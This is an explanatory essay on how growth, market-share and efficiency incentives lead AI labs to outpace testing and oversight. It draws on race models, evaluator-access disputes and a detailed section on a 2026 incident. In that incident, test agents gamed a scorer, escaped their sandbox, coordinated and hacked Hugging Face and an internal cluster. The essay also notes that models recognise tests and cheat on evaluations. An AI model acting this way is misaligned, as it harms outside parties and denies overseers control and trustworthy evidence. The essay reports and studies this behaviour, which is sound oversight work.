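# How growth, market share and efficiency incentives lead firms to scale AI capability faster than oversight

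## How ordinary business goals can produce danger

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The newest models can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. As of December 2026, the leading labs are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, put the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

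AI labs sell subscriptions to individuals and charge businesses according to how much they use a model, either inside their own products or for work their staff used to do. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, points out that most people encounter the technology indirectly, through banks, social media platforms and news organisations. The companies that build AI and the companies that use it all want to grow, keep their customers and cut costs. The worry is that, even if nobody intends harm, these aims together increase what AI systems can do faster than people can test, supervise and correct them.

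### From training to release

A lab first trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, of which there are billions or more, until the model predicts its data well. The lab then usually trains it further on tasks where success earns a reward (reinforcement learning). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and reports that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

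Next, a company typically uses the model internally, often before customers get it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, running internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners. Staff may use an internal model to write the company's code or help train the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) therefore describes internal use as "upstream" of release, since what a lab does with its best model in private affects what it can sell later, and when.

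Testing overlaps with both of these stages. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. The lab runs most evaluations itself, but it may also invite an outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, to test its models or inspect its practices. Release, the last stage, makes the model available to customers or the public.

A company can scale AI capability too fast without releasing anything, even though release is the stage outsiders see. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote on X afterwards that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported.

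### Capability, oversight and the gap between them

Capability here means what an AI system can do, including how long and how independently it can work. Oversight means the testing, monitoring, human review and outside scrutiny that people use to find and correct what an AI system does wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, includes evaluations before deployment, consultation with experts inside and outside the company, monitoring after release and investigation of serious incidents. It is a safety framework, a published policy in which a company sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

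The oversight gap is the distance between what a system can do and what its overseers can reliably check. It can widen while oversight gets better. Take some invented numbers. One year, a model can complete tasks that would take a person four hours, and reviewers can reliably check tasks of up to three hours. A year later the model manages sixteen-hour tasks, and the reviewers, who now have better tools, manage six. Oversight has doubled, and the gap has gone from one hour to ten. If C is capability and O is oversight, both in hours of work, the gap is

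G = C − O

and G grows in any period when C gains more hours than O does. Suppose instead that both had quadrupled, to sixteen and twelve. The gap would still have grown, to four hours, although reviewers could check the same fraction of the model's range as before. Whether that second case is any worse than the starting point depends on how much damage a model can do in the unchecked part.

Real oversight has no agreed unit of measurement, so the evidence is indirect, and it is mixed, as the arithmetic would suggest. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems are on the whole becoming more reliable and secure, and that attacks designed to get round safeguards succeed less often than before. They also found that testing before release had become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a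 model instead of weeks. Anthropic warned investors in a prospectus that its ability to measure its models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what the developers intend) "may decline" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Growth, market share and efficiency

**Growth** is rising revenue and, for shareholders, a rising valuation. It does a lot of good. Revenue pays for computing and for safety research, and wide use spreads whatever benefits the technology has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as he writes in an essay of September 2026. The growth so far has been extraordinary. OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, went from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An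 update on AI's most important number*, while Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. (Such figures are soft. In October Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion.)

Pursuing growth can widen the gap between capability and oversight because companies commit money before the growth arrives. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate the commitments equal nearly twelve years of sales, so the company has planned on being far bigger than it is. It had $131 billion in cash in October, so it isn't short of money, but a slower development schedule would upset the plan. The pressure is more immediate at OpenAI.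 Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualised revenue in November was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's hopes, and that insiders blamed the weak debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. The company had lost $13.5 billion on operations in the last quarter. If the insiders are right, customers' spending depends on the next model being clearly better, which gives managers a reason to train it soon.

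**Market share** is a firm's position relative to its rivals. It differs from growth, since a monopolist would still want to grow and firms in a stagnant market would still compete for customers. Competing for market share has the usual benefits of competition, because it lowers prices, gives customers more choice, and hurts sellers whose products don't work. The lead can also change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reported that Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026.

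Time pressure can widen the gap between AI capability and oversight. A lab that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, a trade-off Bengio and colleagues describe. A firm's cost of delay is what it loses by releasing or training a model later. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that labs must also keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

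**Efficiency** means getting the same output with less labour or computing. It makes services cheaper and frees people for other work, and a model that reads code may catch bugs a tired engineer would miss. But it widens the gap between capability and oversight when the labour a company saves also served as a check. Engineers who approve a program written by a model may not understand it as well as if they had written it themselves. Cheaper computing also widens the gap, because the same budget buys more AI work for the same number of people to review. In its prospectus, again as Nolan quotes it, Anthropic acknowledges that its models write a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine that work.

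Inside a lab, efficiency also increases capability through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of this process. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which combines the incentives for growth, market share and efficiency in one business plan.

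### Costs that fall on other people

Sensible firms can produce a bad result. Suppose that skipping a driver's rest stop saves a haulage firm $100 a trip but adds $150 to the expected cost of crashes. The firm bears $30 of that cost through damaged lorries and higher insurance premiums, and other road users bear the remaining $120. Skipping the stop therefore gains the firm $70 but leaves everyone, including the firm, $50 worse off overall. The $120 is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. It would exist even if the firm had no competitors.

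If the firm has a rival, skipping the rest stop lets it charge $70 less, and the rival loses contracts until it skips the stop too. Prices fall, and both firms end up with about the same market share and profit as before, but the roads are more dangerous. An owner who cares about the crashes would like to restore the stop, but a firm that does so alone must charge $70 more than its competitor. This is a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety effort because rivals might. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern among AI developers, who may all invest less in safety than they would prefer and keep much the same relative positions. Amodei, who runs one of these developers, also uses the phrase "race to the bottom" and says that commercial incentives spur the race.

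The haulier's $120 has counterparts in AI. If someone uses a model to make a fake sexual image of a real person, the victim bears most of the harm. Bengio and colleagues use this case to show how a product can cost its maker less than it costs society. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can lose no more than it owns, so others would bear any damage beyond that. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus says little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because a prospectus is written for investors, but it also shows that a company raising money mainly has to count its investors' losses.

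AI also has positive externalities. A lab won't collect the full value of a disease cured or a scientific problem solved with its model. If the benefits it doesn't capture exceed the harms it doesn't pay for, the same reasoning implies that labs move too slowly. Discussions of AI races often omit this possibility, but a fair argument has to include it.

### Why nobody has to do anything wrong

Business incentives can create risk through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. Imagine that a sales manager asks to release a model close to a rival's launch, because customers are choosing suppliers that month. The head of testing accepts two weeks because that was enough last time. The finance director gives scarce computing to paying customers, and an engineer lets the model review code that nobody has time to read. Each of them could defend the decision to a fair-minded colleague,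 but the new model is more capable than the last one, and fewer people have spent less time checking it. This kind of risk differs from malice, where someone uses AI to do harm, and from a plain accident, where a system fails although people took proper care. It can arise even when firms know the dangers, since the labs publish warnings about their own products.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competitive pressure often acts indirectly, through mechanisms such as evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment, and that researchers need to establish those effects in each setting. In risk analysis, the hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. Competitive pressure may raise the hazard, but a firm can still operate for years without a disaster.

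### A claim that could be false

The testable claim is that growth, market share and efficiency incentives cause firms to scale AI capability faster than they would if they bore all the consequences, good and bad. "Scale" covers training and internal use as well as release. Nobody can observe a firm that bears all these consequences, so the evidence must be indirect.

The claim that commercial incentives lead labs to scale AI capability faster than oversight would be stronger if labs cut testing short when a rival launched, loosened their own limits and cited competition as the reason, or slowed down once a law or an insurer made them pay for harm. Shorter testing windows alone are weaker evidence, because better tools might do the same testing in less time. The claim would be weaker if labs regularly and voluntarily gave up revenue for safety, or if tougher competition went with more spending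 on safety. It would also be weaker if a government laboratory with no customers scaled just as fast, since that would point to another cause, such as scientific ambition or rivalry between states.

There is already some evidence that commercial pressure doesn't determine every decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* records that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. This was pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But the August pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's own models, and the embarrassment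 gave the company a selfish reason to be careful. Two weeks is also short compared with the months it takes to build a model.

The law also requires at least one lab to consider more than its stockholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance those interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz nonetheless concludes from the same filing that Anthropic won't slow its capabilities work unless the rest of the industry does too, even though people inside the labs have been calling for a slowdown.

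Theoretical results are also mixed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies an AI model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, which corresponds to a frontier lab, may invest too little because others keep part of the value its safety work creates. The risks considered include toxic output, misuse and misinformation, some of which customers can notice and punish. The product companies would have much less reason to pay for safety against a hazard that no customer sees before it happens.

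## Why testing and supervision grow more slowly than capability

A lab that wants a more capable model can buy most of what it needs. It rents more computing power, trains for longer, hires engineers and uses its existing models to help build the next one. Oversight needs some of the same things, but it also needs things a company can't buy in large quantities: people who know what to look for, enough time to examine the model, access to it, and tests that a strong model can still fail.

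METR, an outside evaluator, has roughly estimated how much AI labour speeds up capability gains. It had staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

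Oversight has no such index, so the case that it grows more slowly has to come from looking at its parts.

### What holds back each part

Tests become less informative as models improve. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks shortly before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks could not give METR the upper bound it wanted on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on background trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI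 research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

Replacing an outdated test gets more expensive as models improve, because the new test has to be hard for the new model. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find serious flaws that nobody has published. To do it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Few people can write such tests, and the labs want to hire many of them.

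Testing is also limited by time. If a model can work on a task for three days, one attempt takes three days, and an evaluator needs many attempts to tell whether a behavior is consistent or a fluke. Running attempts in parallel saves time only if the evaluator has the capacity. Axios found that outside testers often share a single connection to the model and soon hit a usage limit. Once they do, adding a second team of experts would not speed up the testing, because both teams would share the same limit.

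Extra testing time doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise tests. An evaluation is useful because a model's behaviour in the test is a guide to its behaviour in real use. If a model can tell the two apart and acts differently, many good results may show only how it acts when it detects signs of a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but more capable models are also better at spotting what remains artificial. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models also increasingly cheat on evaluations.

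Monitoring, the continuous checking of running models, has to grow with both use and capability. Software can do much of the reading, but a person has to decide what an alert means. Human review is even slower to expand, because people read code about as fast as they did last year and companies have been reducing review to save labour.

Some safety research also can't start early. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't deceive or act on their own in any coherent way. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". If he is right, part of the lag is unavoidable, because researchers can't find out how a capable model goes wrong until they have one. His argument defends his own company's past choices, but that doesn't make it wrong.

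### A backlog in numbers

Suppose that a full test takes a lab's testing team eight weeks and a new model arrives every six. After T weeks the number of models without a completed test is about

T/6 − T/8 = T/24

so the backlog grows by one model every 24 weeks. In 48 weeks eight models arrive and the team tests six. The delay for each model grows too. The first goes straight into testing, the second waits two weeks, the third waits four, and the eighth, which arrives at the end of week 42, waits fourteen. The team finishes with it in week 64, by which time the lab has three newer models.

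The lab could clear the backlog by adding a third more testing capacity, by cutting the test to six weeks, or by testing only three models in every four. (It could also bring out a model every eight weeks instead of six, which is pacing, and accept the cost of delay.)

A lab that wants to grow has an incentive to get all its models earning revenue. If it is growing fast, it can afford more testers and may well hire them, but shortening the tests is easier while it looks for them. Competition for market share strengthens the pressure to shorten tests, because a rival can launch within weeks, while training an evaluator takes months. The drive for efficiency discourages hiring extra staff at all and favours skipping tests, usually on the grounds that a model is only a small update to one the team has already tested. That may be true of most updates, but someone has to judge which ones are small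 before seeing any test results.

Cutting a test's length by a quarter probably reduces its value by more than a quarter. A hurried team is most likely to drop the parts that take longest, in which a model works alone for days. But length is a poor measure of a test's quality, because a team that drops only duplicated checks may lose almost none of the test's value.

Outside reviews show a roughly similar lag. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 covering Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR (2026) published its review of one section in May. By then Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, though METR still expected it to revise the report in line with the review. The next review took about as long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July.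 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Sixteen weeks is a long time to wait for an outside check on an early warning, although Anthropic had done its own assessment much sooner.

### Counting incidents and money

The most quoted statistic is the number of documented AI incidents in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field. That number rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, as cited in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026). It would rise if AI systems became less safe, but also if more people used them or journalists took more interest. Because it isn't adjusted for use, it can't show that each system has become more dangerous. It does show that any safeguards companies added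 in 2025 didn't stop the total from rising.

Wray also relays the Index's finding that reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which test things such as safety and fairness, remains sparse compared with reporting on capability benchmarks. That fits the idea that firms put their effort where customers look. But a company may run a safety test and keep the result to itself, so the finding measures disclosure better than it measures effort. (Wray's firm advises on AI governance and has an interest in the conclusion.)

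Direct figures for effort are harder to find. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising risks, but the phrase is too vague to show how much. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) is more specific. It says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate frontier AI independently. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. This estimate uses two round numbers and covers one partnership, not Anthropic's whole safety budget. The share of staff and computing each lab gives to safety, counted the same way at every lab, would be much better evidence.

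### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure of supervision at a frontier lab happened during a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran copies of the models as agents, which work through tasks by taking actions on a computer. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models carry so that it could measure the models' full ability.

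Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck on these kept trying, and some found that a service they all used to install software could also let them message each other and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another safety group, counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this service in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

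The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test, and their reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. Much of their later effort, including the attack, went into learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the break-in could not have improved any score. Some agents described the attack as unauthorised in their reasoning, and a few of those refused to take part, while others carried on.

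The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and copied four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this coming together for weeks. The technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August gives this sequence:

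| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test run using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber testing on 7 July |
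| 8–13 July | Agents built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | The tests continued |
| 19–21 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated, linked the activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and went public |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to identify its own models as the source. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among its main takeaways that OpenAI did not know at the time that its models were involved.

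OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is for the late-August version, which OpenAI had improved with hindsight, so an earlier version might have done worse. Even so, the larger weakness was that nobody had extended the monitoring to these tests, where the most capable model was running with the fewest restrictions. Monitoring also would not have helped with the decision of 27 June, when staff had the alert, found the cause and let the run continue.

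It is less clear whether commercial pressure caused any of this. OpenAI blames training that had rewarded cheating, tasks with no safe way to give up, gaps in monitoring and slow escalation. It does not mention a launch date, and the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a shared system, which looks impatient, but it may also have just been confident in its repair. The incident is strong evidence that an oversight gap existed, but it provides little evidence of why.

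### Who lets the evaluators in

Nearly everything in the table above relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood to investigate, and it set the dates and the questions. They could examine what the agents did, but not what the supervisors missed. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, lists in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* what the agreement left out: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

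The investigators originally had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data, bringing the total to six days. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the team had no access to the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, and that it analysed the transcripts with a model that had itself taken part. The reader argued that this method would fail if models were seriously trying to deceive their overseers.

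METR depends on the companies even though it takes no payment from them for such work. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it needs strong working relationships with companies and was conscious of the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though METR stands by its conclusions. Chan told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

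A company can quietly punish a harsh evaluator by sending the next model a week later, narrowing the questions or asking another organisation instead. But it gains nothing from an evaluator that nobody believes, so it has a reason to tolerate some bad news, especially when customers, investors or legislators are watching. Evaluators' access had been improving even before the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR documented dozens of episodes in which agents had acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After the break-in, METR asked companies to log such episodes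 systematically and investigate the worst.

### Evaluators inside the building

The labs' main answer so far is the embedded evaluator, someone from an outside organisation who works inside the lab with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also reveals little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model or how staff respond to alerts, which were the weak points at OpenAI.

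Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their reasoned conclusions. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

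METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up shows the benefits and limits of this kind of access. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data that no ordinary tester would get, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from what readers could see. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason but also serves its commercial interests. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. But an outsider who doubts the speedup figure of "around twice" still has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

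OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four participating organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what goes on inside models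 and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of the promise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, which at least lets readers see where the gaps are and discount the conclusion. But staff will speak less frankly if the company must confirm their remarks before publication.

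The harshest criticism comes from Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants. The criticism about authority seems stronger than the one about independence, since METR's work has included findings that the companies hosting it can't have welcomed.

 

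Neither METR nor the evaluators at OpenAI can stop a training run or delay a release. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, says outside testers can find faults but can't change what a company does without measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix what they find. Anthropic acknowledged part of this when it announced the Accenture partnership. It said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

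### Can AI speed up oversight too?

AI that speeds up research should also speed up checking, which is a strong objection to the argument so far. AI can write tests, run them overnight and read more transcripts than any human team would finish. The investigators at OpenAI could not have covered their material in six days without it. A company can also evidently expand oversight quickly when it decides that it must. After the incident, OpenAI made monitoring of models' reasoning compulsory for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

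How much AI speeds up testing depends on how much of the work it can do. If AI can do five weeks of the eight-week test described earlier five times faster, the test takes four weeks, one for AI's share and three for human judgement, negotiating access and waiting for answers from the developer. If a new model still arrives every six weeks, the backlog disappears. But if AI also speeds up development so that a model arrives every three weeks, sixteen models arrive in 48 weeks and the team tests twelve. The backlog is then twice as large as before, although testing is twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the test would still take three weeks, and the team would only just keep up.

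These numbers are invented, and more realistic ones could favour oversight. A lab could automate more of the judgement, or agree evaluators' access in advance, which is one practical benefit of having them on site. It is harder to establish whether the checker can be trusted. In an experiment described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one model reviewed another's actions and flagged any sign that it was pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A lab's newest model is usually its strongest, so the monitor will often be an older, weaker model or a copy of the model under suspicion, which may share its faults.

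## The race to be first when the risk is shared

A lab whose testers have fallen behind could wait for them. Economists and philosophers have used formal models, or simplified mathematical descriptions, to work out why a lab that understands the danger might not wait. The models assume that whoever finishes first gets a prize, that being careful takes time, and that an accident at one developer hurts them all. Mathematics can show what follows from these assumptions but not whether they fit the AI industry.

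### Trading care for speed

The best-known model of this race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how careful to be, but being careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful that team was. So each team wants to be careful in case it wins, but being more careful makes it less likely to win.

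Each team's skill c is a random number between 0 and μ, and its safety level s runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Companies rarely hate each other that much, but a firm whose business depended on being first might have a high e.

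If two teams are both completely safe, and μ and e both equal 1, each team wins half the time and disaster never happens, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%. Its AI would avoid disaster only nine times in ten, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.54. The rival's expected payoff falls to 0.41, and the chance of disaster rises to 6%. The rival has the same incentive to cut its own safety.

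The teams stop cutting when they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose all n teams have safety s and one of them cuts it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains seε/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

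s = μ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). (If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions.)

In the two-team example, safety settles at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it did when both were safe, but its expected payoff has halved to 0.25. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care how safe its winning AI would be, while a little extra speed is worth as much as before. If the enmity were halved, two teams would take full precautions, but five would still run a 60% risk of disaster.

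Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' skill can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own skill before choosing, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. If every team's skill is public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. Frontier labs see each other's products and benchmark scores, so they are probably closer to this case than to having no information.

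Adding teams lowers the risk, rather than raising it, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

The teams in this model choose once and never react to each other, so it is a limited guide to companies that release several products a year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do respond to each other over time. Hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to keep to a slower pace, so the 2013 result is a poor argument for secrecy.

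### Racing for something not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which delays its arrival but lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone.

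A firm that takes time to be careful may lose the race if it has several rivals, whereas with none it would only finish later. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, even if the industry's total staff and computing power do not grow. The added danger therefore comes from dividing the same resources among more competitors.

The model also has a critical market size. Above it, so much effort goes into speed that AGI becomes a bad bet even for the firm that builds it, and the firms race anyway. Some invented numbers make this less strange. Suppose the prize is worth 60, doom would cost every firm 100, and the winner's AI causes doom with probability 40%, whichever firm wins. The winner can expect

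0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4

so on average even the winner would be better off if nobody built AGI. A losing firm expects −40, because it suffers the same catastrophe and gets no prize. As long as somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be the one. Wioletta Dziuda's short answer to why they would still race, in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, is "Because other firms are racing."

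This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn that AI could cause a catastrophe while spending billions on it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the same article. A rule that binds every firm would let each be more careful without falling behind its competitors, so a purely selfish firm might want one. But an executive who thought the danger was small and wanted to look responsible might say much the same things.

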